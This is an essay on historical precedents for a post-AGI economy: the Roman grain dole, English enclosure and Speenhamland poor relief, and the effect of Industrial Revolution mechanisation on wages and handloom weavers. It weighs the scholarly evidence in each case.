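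De Ligt (2012), in *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers*, calls the old view that the free population declined in the republic's last century "untenable". Rosenstein (2004), in *Rome at War*, had already used demographic comparisons with other pre-modern societies to reopen the question of how warfare affected Roman farms. Historians still disagree, and their highest counts of Roman citizens are three or four times their lowest. Even historians who reject the old view accept that some slave estates grew and that conquest made the rich vastly richer. A growing population can also become poorer when land is scarce. But if the estates came mostly after 100 BC, they cannot account for most of the people who bought Gracchus's grain in 123 BC.

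### Two opposite warnings

Writers who agree on little else now cite the dole as a warning. *History, Now Rhyming*, an article on the conservative American site RedState, compares it with US food benefits and argues that such programmes always expand, that politicians use them to win votes, and that the dole's cost helped drive emperors to debase the coinage. Betteridge (2026), in *Frumentatio!*, attacks Elon Musk's proposal that the US government send people a "universal high income" to make up for jobs lost to AI. In Betteridge's view, such payments would leave the ownership of AI unchanged and make displaced workers dependent and easy to control, as the dole did in Rome.

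RedState's best-supported claim is that the dole was hard to stop. Sulla tried to end it and failed. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Augustus*, Augustus wrote that he had wanted to abolish the distributions for good but expected someone to revive them to win popularity. The dole also grew, though not steadily. The number of recipients seems to have risen about eightfold in some thirty years before Caesar cut it. The ration then stayed the same for about two centuries, until third-century emperors added olive oil and, reportedly, pork. The army cost several times as much as the dole, so it is a likelier source of pressure on the coinage.

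There is much less evidence that the dole made Romans idle. Cicero, in another part of the speech on Attalus, reported that respectable citizens had opposed Gracchus's law because they thought it would draw the masses from work into idleness. The historian Sallust wrote that handouts tempted young farm labourers to the city. Augustus complained that people relied on the dole and neglected farming. None of the three based his claim on a count, and all belonged to a class that disapproved of the poor. Suetonius mentions that Augustus tried issuing tickets for four months' grain at a time so that collecting it would not keep taking people away from their work. Recipients evidently had work, and they needed it because the ration could not feed a family.

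The weakest part of Betteridge's account is its opening, on the slave estates. It also makes the dole a device of those who had taken the land, whereas Gracchus carried it against leading senators and died in political violence two years later. There is better support for the idea that grain could keep the poor quiet. Plutarch writes that Cato extended the dole because Caesar was gathering a following among the poor, and that the danger passed. Cato opposed popular politics, which makes the motive believable. Rome under Augustus comes even closer to what Betteridge fears, with a single ruler paying from a private fortune. In an inscription, Augustus records supplying grain and money tickets to 100,000 people or more whenever taxes fell short, and takes credit for ending a food crisis within days.

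However, the grain never reliably kept Rome quiet. Caesar won the consulship, Rome's highest office, within a few years of Cato's concession. RedState quotes the historian Guy de la Bédoyère on two riots. In 75 BC a crowd angry about grain chased the consuls through the city, and in AD 190, more than two centuries into the imperial dole, another crowd blamed a shortage on the emperor Commodus's chamberlain and got his head on a pole. A regular supply made hunger rarer but also gave people someone to blame when grain ran short.

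### A crowd close to the palace

Rome is good evidence that a transfer can last for centuries when rulers fear a crowd near the seat of power. Grain distributions ran from 123 BC to at least the 270s AD, with a break under Sulla, and continued through civil wars and the change from republic to monarchy. Emperors kept distributing grain long after the recipients' votes had ceased to matter. Casual labourers in a city full of slaves probably had little bargaining power as workers either. This makes Rome more relevant to a post-AGI economy than most cases, because the recipients' influence over the government seems to have come from their numbers and nearness, which do not depend on anyone needing their work. The evidence for this is that Cato and Augustus both gave grain reluctantly. One city cannot show how often such a threat produces redistribution elsewhere.

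If fear of the crowd kept the dole going, it also explains why the dole reached so few people. De Ligt puts the population of Italy at about six million, so the roughly 520,000 people who received the grain or lived with someone who did were less than a tenth of Italy's population and an even smaller share of the empire's. Sicilian farmers grew much of the grain but had no comparable influence over the government. People who cite the dole for or against a universal income are relying on a scheme that excluded nearly everyone Rome ruled.

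The dole also cannot show how a guaranteed income affects people's willingness to work or take part in politics. It never provided a full income, and no ancient author compared Rome with a similar city that had no dole. Romans began to receive free grain only a few decades before they lost their say in government, during a period of civil wars, so even with much better records it would be hard to separate the effects of the grain from those of the wars.

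## Parish records on enclosure and poor relief in England

The Roman evidence comes from a single city, but England around 1800 had about 15,000 parishes, units of local government that usually matched a village. Many of them left maps, crop surveys, tax returns and records of payments to the poor. Neighbouring parishes often followed different rules, so economists can compare them to test claims that earlier writers repeated but could not check.

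Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, made two of these stories famous in *The Great Transformation* (1944). In the first, landowners fenced off shared land and pushed country people towards the factories. In the second, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire tried to guarantee the poor an income and made them poorer. People now cite the first as a warning about who will own AI and the second as a warning against a guaranteed income.

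### Shared fields and Acts of Parliament

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes had land that nobody held as private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) uses Barton-upon-Humber as an example. Farmers there owned strips of land scattered across three large open fields. The commons, made up of meadows, marsh and rough pasture, surrounded the fields. Local people had rights over all this land, including land that belonged to others. They could graze animals on the stubble after harvest, cut turf and furze for fuel, and dig clay and stone for building.

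Enclosure ended these rights, gathered the strips into compact farms and put fences or hedges around them. Landowners had enclosed land bit by bit for centuries, but enclosing a whole parish took the agreement of every owner. In the eighteenth century, a new procedure let landowners ask Parliament to overrule objectors. They hired a lawyer to draft a bill and posted notice of it on the church door for three summer Sundays. They sent the bill to Parliament with a list showing each landowner, the value of their holding and whether they consented. Parliament usually expected consent from the owners of at least three-quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones. People without land could object but did not count towards consent. A committee of MPs checked the bill against the rules of the House, and if it became law, commissioners mapped the parish, heard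 claims and awarded the new plots.

Landowners paid for enclosure in proportion to their holdings. The historian Michael Turner estimated the average cost at £12 an acre or more, so a farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Small owners who could not borrow may have had to sell. After enclosure, three families owned 63% of the parish of Barton.

### Harvests and ownership

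Historians have argued for two centuries about whether enclosure produced more food. In 1808 Arthur Young, an agricultural writer, put the gain in wheat yields at 50%. The economic historian Robert Allen later reanalysed 231 farms from Young's 1768–70 tour and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed land. In further work Allen put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9%. Rents still rose after enclosure, and Allen inferred that its main effect was to make the countryside more unequal. Young's farms may be a poor sample, though, since the only clue to how he chose them is a remark about meeting the farmers at York races.

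A further problem with all such comparisons is that parishes chose whether to petition for an Act. Owners who had already enclosed most of their land had little to gain and often did not petition, so many parishes without an Act already had the benefits of enclosure. Heldring and colleagues therefore looked for something that changed a parish's chance of getting an Act without directly affecting its harvests, and they used differences between parliamentary committees. MPs from the area usually sat on a bill's committee and had considerable freedom in how strictly they applied the rules. About a fifth of bills failed. For each parish, Heldring and colleagues calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest other parishes that had succeeded. A parish in an area with a high success rate had probably faced a lenient committee, or would have faced one if it had petitioned. This success rate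 was unrelated to how rich or populous a parish had been in 1525, or to how well its land suited wheat.

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer list all 5,383 enclosure Acts. They take harvest data from surveys that officials made around 1836 to value tithes, which were payments of a share of the harvest originally owed to the church. Limiting the sample to parishes with this data leaves 3,641, of which 1,163 had an Act. They found that enclosure by Act raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised the Gini coefficient of land value, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. In the first version of the paper, circulated in 2022, they estimated a 44% increase in yields.

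The 45% estimate applies to parishes where a committee's leniency could make the difference, which tended to be those with the most to gain. For parishes in general, Heldring and colleagues put the effect at about 10%, which is 75% to 78% lower. Their main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8% to over 80%. They repeated the calculation without the closest parishes, in case neighbours shared good soil or good markets. The result held until they had dropped about 100 of the 350, then fell to zero. That would make sense if MPs from further away sat on different committees, but also if nearby parishes had something else in common that raised their yields.

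As a second test, they followed rents that Parliament's inspectors had recorded at several dates for plots owned by charities. Rents rose about 25% after enclosure, which implies a productivity gain of about 7.5% under some strong assumptions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain from enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Young, 1808 | Farms before and after | Wheat yields up 50% |
| Allen, first study | 231 farms from Young's tour | No significant productivity gain |
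| Allen, later study | Open and enclosed parishes | Wheat yields up 1.9% |
| Turner | Mostly open and enclosed parishes | Wheat yields up about 25% |
| Heldring and colleagues | Parishes that a committee could sway | Wheat yields up 45% |
| Heldring and colleagues | Parishes in general | Wheat yields up about 10% |
| Heldring and colleagues | Charity plots before and after | Productivity up about 7.5% |

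The two camps disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Enclosure probably raised output somewhat in most places and a great deal in some. Farmers in enclosed parishes grew more turnips, which restored the soil. They were also more likely to rotate four crops, which was hard to organise when a whole village had to agree on the planting.

Both camps also think that ownership became more unequal, though Heldring and colleagues measured inequality only among people who owned or rented land. Their figures leave out labourers with no plot, who may have lost the most. J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in 1911 that enclosure ruined large numbers of labourers by taking away their grazing and fuel. The economic historian George Boyer thinks they overstated this, because more recent research suggests that only a small share of labourers still had common rights at the time of enclosure and that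 south-eastern England had little open-access common left by 1750. Those who did have rights must have suffered. One, who had owned a cow, complained that "an act of Parliament has taken it from me".

Polanyi also argued, as Karl Marx had before him, that enclosure supplied the factories with workers. Heldring and colleagues tested this with the 1851 census, which recorded each person's birthplace. Enclosed parishes sent more migrants to the industrial north, but mostly because they were close to it, and their migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

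### Is training AI an enclosure?

AI companies train their models on text, pictures and code that millions of people made, usually without asking or paying them. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, compares this with enclosure, since the companies take something that many people built together and put it under private control. In *Will Glovinsky says basic income's appeal today is similar to its roots*, Glovinsky connects Kasy's comparison with a February 2026 paper in which three MIT economists accused AI systems of "expertise theft".

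Vipra (2025) extends the comparison in *AI automation is enclosure*, arguing that the companies are enclosing "economically relevant intellectual capacity", meaning people's ability to earn a living by using their minds. In Vipra's account, they can do so because the law on training data was unsettled, and what companies do when the law is unsettled tends to become the rule. Vipra assumes the companies' claims about their technology are right in order to ask what should follow.

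Vipra's proposed remedy comes from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine accepted that farmers own the improvements they make to land but argued that the earth itself had belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the community a ground rent. He wanted to collect it through a tax on inheritances and pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, as compensation rather than charity. Vipra argues that AI companies similarly owe a data rent, a tax on data that would fund a universal basic income.

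Glovinsky also describes a still earlier plan, by a young schoolteacher named Thomas Spence. In the early 1770s the magistrates of Newcastle tried to enclose the town's common and keep the rent, but the townspeople stopped them. The dispute gave Spence the idea that each parish should own all its land and let it to the highest bidder. The parish would spend part of the rent on schools, hospitals and roads and share out the rest equally every three months. In 1798 Spence put the payment at nearly £10 a year, when a male farm labourer with year-round work earned about £28. The government outlawed Spence's followers in 1817. Only people with recognised claims were compensated for enclosure, and plans to pay everyone else thus remained proposals.

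The comparison with AI is strongest on who gets compensated. Commissioners compensated people who could prove a legal right. Tithe owners received extra land, while some villagers who had used the common by custom got nothing. The New York Times could afford to sue OpenAI and Microsoft over their use of its articles, but someone who spent ten years answering programming questions on a free website probably cannot, and may have no legal claim. Enclosure's procedure was better in some respects, since landowners had to give notice and hear objections beforehand, while AI companies trained their models and faced lawsuits afterward.

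The comparison is much weaker on what people lost. A cow that grazed on the common had nowhere to graze once the fence went up. A photographer whose pictures end up in a training set still has the pictures, and a rival company can train on them too. The closest thing to a fence is the restrictions that websites such as Reddit and Twitter placed on mining their pages, and the websites imposed those themselves. People who like the comparison reply that keeping the pictures is little comfort if a machine that learned from them takes the photographer's customers. That is a fair reply, but the harm it describes comes from competition, since the photographer would lose the same customers to a machine that had learned only from licensed pictures.

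If the aim is to replace lost wages, payments for data would often go to the wrong people. A lorry driver might contribute almost nothing to a training set and still lose a job to AI, while a prolific blogger might lose nothing. Each person's payment would probably be tiny, because a model learns from patterns across many people and would be much the same without any one of them. For that reason, Kasy wants collective control of data instead of individual ownership. Paine, Spence and Vipra would avoid the problem by paying everyone, whatever they contributed or lost.

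Vipra admits a data tax would be hard to design, because companies can easily move data between countries, and suggests taxing data centres instead. Vipra also thinks a data tax may not be the most important policy available. The other big difference is that country people who lost the use of the common could still sell their labour, while people would not have even that if AI did nearly all paid work. Vipra calls this "pauperisation rather than proletarianisation".

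Glovinsky describes the enclosed land as having "belonged to all", but farmers owned their strips, and only particular people had rights to the common. Glovinsky also quotes the 45% rise in yields without mentioning that it applies only to some parishes.

### The bread scale of 1795

Since 1601, English law had required parishes to support their poor from a local tax on property. In the 1790s bad harvests and war with France pushed up the price of wheat, hungry crowds seized grain, and local gentry worried about a revolution like the French one. On 6 May 1795 the Berkshire magistrates met at Speenhamland and adopted a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, based on the price of bread and the size of the family. If wages fell short, the parish made up the difference. Other magistrates had used such scales before, but this one became famous.

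Clark and Page's *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* (2000) gives a later example from Todenham in Gloucestershire, taken from official papers of 1832–33. The parish reckoned that a family needed 1s. 3d. a week for each person, plus 2s. 6d. for the husband and wife together. A couple with four children therefore needed 10 shillings, and if the husband earned 8, the parish added 2.

Critics saw two dangers in this arithmetic. If the husband worked harder and earned 9 shillings, the parish would add only 1, so the family would be no better off. If the farmer cut the wage to 7 shillings, the parish would add 3, so the farmer would save a shilling and the family would lose nothing. Conservative writers have mostly stressed the first danger, and radical writers, including Marx and Friedrich Engels, the second. Both concluded that the supplement had made the rural poor poorer.

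Thomas Malthus had reached much the same conclusion about poor relief in general by 1798, before anyone could have known the bread scale's effects. In the *Essay on the Principle of Population*, he argued that relief encouraged the poor to marry early, have more children than they could feed, and stop working hard.

In 1832, after farm labourers across southern England had rioted and smashed threshing machines, the government appointed a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws. Its report of 1834 blamed relief for idleness, low wages, large families and immorality. The historian R. H. Tawney later called the report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical". According to *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003), the commissioners sent questionnaires to parishes and published the replies in full, in 26 volumes with more than 13,000 pages, but analysed them very little. Their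 main evidence was hundreds of stories from parish officials, mostly clergy, and they hardly ever questioned anyone who received relief. The commissioners had all read and absorbed Malthus before they started.

Parliament acted on the report within months. The New Poor Law of 1834 aimed to give able-bodied people relief only inside a workhouse, under the principle of "less eligibility", which meant that life on relief had to be less appealing than living independently (Darwen, 2026, *Workhouse labour, less eligibility and the new poor law*). Officials never applied the rule fully, but real spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, according to Boyer.

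### Polanyi in the White House

Polanyi took up Speenhamland in the 1930s because Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, two Austrian economists who favoured free markets, were citing it as proof that helping the poor always backfires. Polanyi accepted that it had backfired, but argued that this was because trade unions were illegal, so workers could not resist when farmers cut their pay. With unions, he thought, the same supplement might have raised wages. This was a sensible argument about when the precedent applies, but it relied on an account that Polanyi had taken from the commissioners and their successors. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read a draft in 1943 and warned Polanyi that the scale had been much less universal than the book made out, but the manuscript had already gone to the publisher.

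In 1969 President Richard Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan was developing the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a minimum income to American families with children. That April Martin Anderson, who worked for another Nixon adviser, circulated a short history of such schemes made up of extracts from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*. Polanyi's point about unions mattered little for Anderson's purpose. The memo's lesson was that a minimum income for the poor had become a maximum. Nixon asked Moynihan whether Polanyi had the history right, and Moynihan's staff consulted historians.

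Nixon still announced the plan in August 1969, four months after the memo, and the House of Representatives passed it the next year. It failed in the Senate, where conservatives thought it too generous and some liberals thought it not generous enough. The episode shows that a president weighed a major policy partly on a disputed account of English villages in the 1790s, which his staff had to check in a hurry.

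The Speenhamland story kept coming up in debates over welfare. Anderson quoted Polanyi at length in a 1978 book against welfare, and the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb drew explicit parallels between Speenhamland and the main American programme of cash aid for poor families. Congress ended the entitlement to that aid in 1996. In December 2000 Canada's *National Post* brought up Speenhamland when the prime minister floated a guaranteed income. Block and Somers believe that the story helped bring about the 1996 law. That is harder to prove than that people cited it, because politicians who already disliked welfare could have used the story without being influenced by it. Block and Somers also have a stake in the debate, since Block had argued for a version of guaranteed income and they first presented the paper to a group that studies the idea.

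### Testing the story

But most of their case against the old story comes from other historians' work on parish accounts, so it doesn't depend on their politics. One historian studied sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself and found that none had used the scale for the whole period up to 1834. Another studied more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex and found that spending on relief rose and fell with the price of wheat, whether or not a parish used a scale. Spending dropped almost at once when bread became cheaper, although the commissioners had warned that relief would only grow once people got used to it.

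Other figures don't fit the story either. Wheat output roughly doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture grew by only about 8%, so it is hard to believe that farm workers had stopped working. Farm wages almost doubled between 1790 and 1812, fell sharply after the Napoleonic Wars ended, and recovered a little. That pattern matches grain prices and the post-war slump much better than it matches the bread scale. Block and Somers conclude that relief rose because rural families were losing income from winter farm work, spinning and other crafts, and common land. More speculatively, they also blame the government's return to the gold standard, which kept prices falling and credit scarce.

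Clark and Page devised a sharper test, based on land rents. Landowners ultimately bore most of the cost of relief, because tenants who paid high poor taxes could afford less rent. If relief simply moved money from landowners to the poor, each £1 a parish cut from relief should have raised rents by £1. If relief also made workers idle and discouraged investment, as the commissioners thought, rents should have risen by more than £1. If relief was instead a subsidy to farmers who paid low wages, rents should have risen by less.

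After the 1834 law, average spending on poor relief fell from £0.97 to £0.68 a head in parishes that had spent more than £0.60, but hardly changed in the others. *Welfare reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2019) uses this difference and finds no evidence of any of the social costs that the commissioners had alleged. The result is more persuasive because relief could have encouraged idleness. In 81 of 261 rural parishes, the income guaranteed to a family with three young children was at least as high as the winter wage, so the father gained nothing from earning more. The study's weak point is the rents from before the reform, which Clark and Page had to estimate from a few plots in each parish. Errors in such estimates can hide an effect, especially a small one.

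In the most recent work, *The new poor law and the health of the population*, Green, Mesevage and colleagues (2026) estimate that the cuts in relief raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8% to 10% and shortened rural life expectancy at birth by 2% to 4%. They used data from more than 7,700 rural parishes, according to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025), and traced much of the harm to the end of allowances for large families, especially in counties that had used the Speenhamland system. In an earlier draft, *The New Poor Law and the health of the population*, they found that a 10% cut in relief was associated with 1.5% to 2% more deaths in early childhood. Relief spending fell by nearly half, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

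*The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*, an article for the general public by Szreter, Mooney and colleagues, gives a higher figure of 12.5%, but for all children under ten. All these numbers are estimates. The counties that cut most were poor farming areas, and other hardships of the late 1830s may also have hit them harder. Still, *Welfare cuts and crime* (2023) also suggests the cuts did harm, with evidence that crime rose most where relief fell furthest.

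The critics of relief may have been right on one point. Boyer's "Malthus was right after all" found that birth rates were higher where parishes paid child allowances. But higher birth rates do not show the collapse in work and wages that the commissioners described. On the evidence now available, the precedent used against guaranteed incomes from 1834 to at least 2000 rested on an unsound record. It lasted partly because left and right both repeated it. Marx reached the same conclusion as the commissioners, so readers who distrusted one source could find it in the other.

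### Why parishes paid

If relief did little harm, the debate about AGI can learn more from why parishes paid it. Between 1795 and 1834 England spent far more on its poor than other European countries did, which Boyer attributes to workers' leverage over farmers. Wheat farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, and workers laid off without support might leave for the towns and not come back. Farmers who hired labour dominated most parish councils, so they laid workers off in winter and had the parish support them, partly at the expense of shopkeepers and other taxpayers who hired nobody. The 1834 law weakened these farmers' control over relief, and spending fell.

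This would make the old Poor Law a discouraging precedent. Parishes supported people through the winter because farmers would need them in August, and employers in a post-AGI economy would have no such need for workers. Other historians disagree with Boyer. Steven King argues that north and south had different attitudes to welfare, and Clark and Page also attribute most of the variation between parishes to local taste. In their view, generosity depended less on the harvest than on what local people thought they owed their neighbours, and Parliament overrode those local judgements in 1834 because it believed the commissioners.

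## Long data series on mechanisation, wages and working horses

Historians study how mechanisation affected wages by following pay, prices and output over time. Machines changed the whole British economy, so there is no similar economy without them to use as a comparison. Economists studying enclosure could compare parishes, because Parliament enclosed some and not others. The historians' data series supply most of the numbers that people quote when they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution.

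### How historians measure old wages

Real wages are money wages adjusted for prices, so they measure what workers could buy. Historians collect money wages from sources such as parliamentary inquiries and divide them by a price index, which tracks the cost of goods that working families typically bought. Output is harder to measure. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses estimates of national output for only five years between 1760 and 1860 and interpolates the rest, which makes the series look smoother than the economy was. The census began in 1801, so the paper estimates the workforce of 1760 by assuming that the same share of people worked then. Profits are calculated by subtracting wages and rent from output, so errors in those figures carry over into profits.

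Each step leaves room for disagreement, and the price index has caused the most disagreement. Charles Feinstein published a pessimistic wage series in 1998, and Allen later recalculated it with a revised price index. Gregory Clark's index and wage data make workers look much better off, as do the estimates of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) compares these results.

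| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, as first published by Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data in Crafts | 38% |

In Feinstein's wage series, workers' pay grew about a quarter as fast as output over these sixty years, while in Clark's it grew at least as fast as output. Allen argues that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some respects and worse in others, and that an index combining the best of both is close to Feinstein's.

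The rival series agree on some of the timing. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that average real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1810s even on Clark's figures, and until the mid to late 1820s on Feinstein's or Allen's. Nearly everyone accepts that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s.

### Engels' pause

Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in a book published in 1845, at about the time the pause was ending. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

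Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise with one model. New machines raised the demand for capital, meaning factories, equipment, housing and later railways. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit doubled, from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their growing income. By about 1850 they had accumulated enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then rose with productivity. In Allen's simulations the pause disappears if the population does not grow, because the country no longer has to equip so many extra workers.

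Allen had too few years of real data to estimate the model statistically, so he chose its parameters to match the period before 1860, including the shift of income from wages to profits. The model's close fit to the history of wages and output in those years is therefore weaker support than it seems. The recovery in the model also depends on capital not easily replacing labour, so that building more of it eventually makes each worker more valuable. AGI would undermine that condition, since owners could add machines that do the work without people.

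Crafts thinks the pause in wage growth was much smaller. Better data on national output, published in 2015, show that output per worker rose 44% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose 27%. That gap is far smaller than the one between the earlier figures of 46% and 12%, which Carl Benedikt Frey's 2019 book on automation had repeated.

Crafts's other objection concerns prices. Britain produced a great deal of cloth, which was getting much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on other things. Wages therefore grew faster relative to the prices of what Britain made than relative to the prices of what workers bought. The first measure shows how income was divided between workers and owners, and the second shows how well workers lived. Allen had only the second measure and used it for both purposes.

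By the first measure, labour's share of national income hardly fell over the long run. It was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits grew from 17% to 31%, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to under 9%. Allen's later work, using contemporary lists of families by class and income, also puts labour's share at 57% in both 1798 and 1846. It now looks doubtful that British industrialists took a growing share of national income from their workers, though the claim that most workers gained little for two generations looks much safer.

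The British wage record only partly reassures anyone worried about AGI. Crafts's main point is that the Industrial Revolution was slow. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, and steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830. The population was growing about three times as fast as in the early eighteenth century. By the older relationship between population and wages, this should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose slightly. Crafts concludes that people who want a precedent for fast, labour-saving technology that sharply reduces labour's share "must look elsewhere". If AI raises productivity much faster than steam did, the British series cannot show what would happen to wages.

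### Ricardo and the weavers

National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. The best-known losers are the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. The best-known witness, David Ricardo, was the leading economist of the day, and he told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably. In a private letter he wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need workers.

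Ricardo's earlier confidence had a precedent. Inventors had mechanised cotton spinning from the 1770s, and after riots in 1779 workers stopped attacking the machines. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought this was because weaving quickly absorbed anyone the machines displaced. Cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, whose number rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806. Their pay rose too, in what historians call the golden age of the handloom weaver. The Hammonds wrote that many economists of the time assumed other machines would be just as painless.

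The figures below combine counts of weavers and looms from Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) with pay from a series that George Wood compiled in 1910. Twelve old pence made a shilling.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 240 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99 pence |
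| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75 pence (1830) |
| 1850 | 43,000 | about 250,000 | 97% | – |

Weavers were paid by the piece, so their weekly earnings varied a lot. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries that Parliament held because weavers were petitioning for help, which gave them a motive to exaggerate. Allen checked the series by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's expenses from the market price of a standard cloth. The remainder, which went to the weaver, followed much the same path. Even after adjusting for prices, Acemoglu and Johnson find that pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. That figure understates the loss because weavers also came to work longer hours. In the golden age a weaver might work four days a week, but by the 1830s people reported weavers working six days of 14 to 16 hours for far less money.

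Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but the dates in the table only partly fit that explanation. By 1820 weekly pay had already fallen by almost 60%, yet power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Over the same years 56,000 more people took up the trade, which was easy to learn and paid better than most other jobs in Lancashire. Overcrowding probably explains a good part of the early fall. The loom better explains why pay never recovered and why the trade then vanished.

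The evidence about Ricardo's motives is also circumstantial. In 1819 he joined a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, and soldiers broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester that many angry weavers had attended. Acemoglu and Johnson infer that these events changed his mind, because he had rejected the same theoretical argument when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. Nobody has found a passage in which Ricardo says that they did. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read the new chapter more optimistically, as arguing that higher productivity would raise saving and eventually the demand for workers.

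Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity always raises wages. Employers pay according to what one more worker would add, not according to output per head. Power looms can double the cloth made per worker while making an extra worker worth almost nothing to the employer. On their account, wages rise when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains and either technology also creates new tasks for people or other industries expand enough to hire them. British workers in 1820 had few of these advantages. Unions were illegal, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and new tasks did not become widespread until after about 1850. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) presents the weavers as a warning about AI for the same reasons.

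According to Allen, the first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, was about half as fast as a good handloom weaver. It was profitable because weavers had become so expensive, because factory owners could run it for longer hours, and because they hired women to mind it at lower wages. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned the modest wages of the 1770s, a power loom would have needed to be twice as fast to compete, a speed engineers did not reach until about 1820.

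Ulster offers a rough comparison. Its linen weavers worked for much lower wages, and they kept their handlooms through the 1840s, although the machines that wove cotton could weave linen with small changes. Mill owners there installed power looms only in the 1850s, after the Irish Famine and emigration had made labour scarcer and more expensive. High pay thus gives employers a reason to automate, so it offers little protection to highly paid lawyers and programmers.

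### What became of the workers

Schneider, who with Vipond argued for studying shocks of this size, has since shown that even the optimistic account of mechanised spinning was mistaken. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* covers the hand spinning of wool, flax and cotton, which employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, around 1770. Nearly all were women, who fitted spinning around farm work and earned money from it when the farms had no work for them. Within a few decades, machines had taken over almost all of this work. In 1851, textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

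No one counted the unemployed at the time, so Schneider read more than 200 written sources. The most useful are Arthur Young's tours of around 1770 and the replies that parishes sent to the Royal Commission on the Poor Laws in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported no work for them. Schneider also compared places that appear in both sources. In Young's time, more than 40% of these places had spinning and all had work of some kind. By the 1830s, none reported spinning and half reported little or irregular work.

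These replies were sent to the inquiry whose report blamed poverty on idleness. Officials who wrote that women had no work were giving evidence against that conclusion, which makes them more believable, though they also had a motive to excuse their spending on relief. The post-war slump in farming must account for some of the shortage of work, but several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The Hammonds' account of a painless transition is accurate for the cotton districts, where men and some former spinners took up weaving, but it leaves out women in the rest of the country.

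The most detailed study of displaced workers covers a later trade, English bootmaking. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper in which Hillary Vipond used 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911 to examine the trade as it mechanised. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. In her thesis, also called *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond concludes that the speed of adoption determines who suffers. When adoption is slow, some demand for old skills remains, existing workers meet it, and newcomers have to look elsewhere for work.

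Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in American payrolls. Platypus Economics cites the bootmakers as proof that a labour-saving technology can transform work without cutting the number of workers, and the totals support this. But England's population roughly doubled between 1851 and 1911, so a constant number of bootmaking jobs meant a shrinking share of all jobs, and young men who would once have become bootmakers had to find other work.

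### Whether it worked out in the end

Optimists can point to a long record of recovery. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of 127 studies of industrialised countries since the 1980s, found the net effect of technology on employment more positive than negative. It also reports little sign that new technology has caused widespread unemployment over the centuries. Schneider and Vipond agree that more jobs have appeared than disappeared over the last 200 years. In Britain the growth began early. The number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 9% to 15% of all families. Crafts treats this rise as evidence of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Johnson date to later decades.

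How good this record looks depends heavily on the end date. By Allen's figures, real wages had grown a quarter as much as output per worker by 1840. By 1900 they had nearly caught up, having risen about 150% since 1780, compared with about 177% for output per worker.

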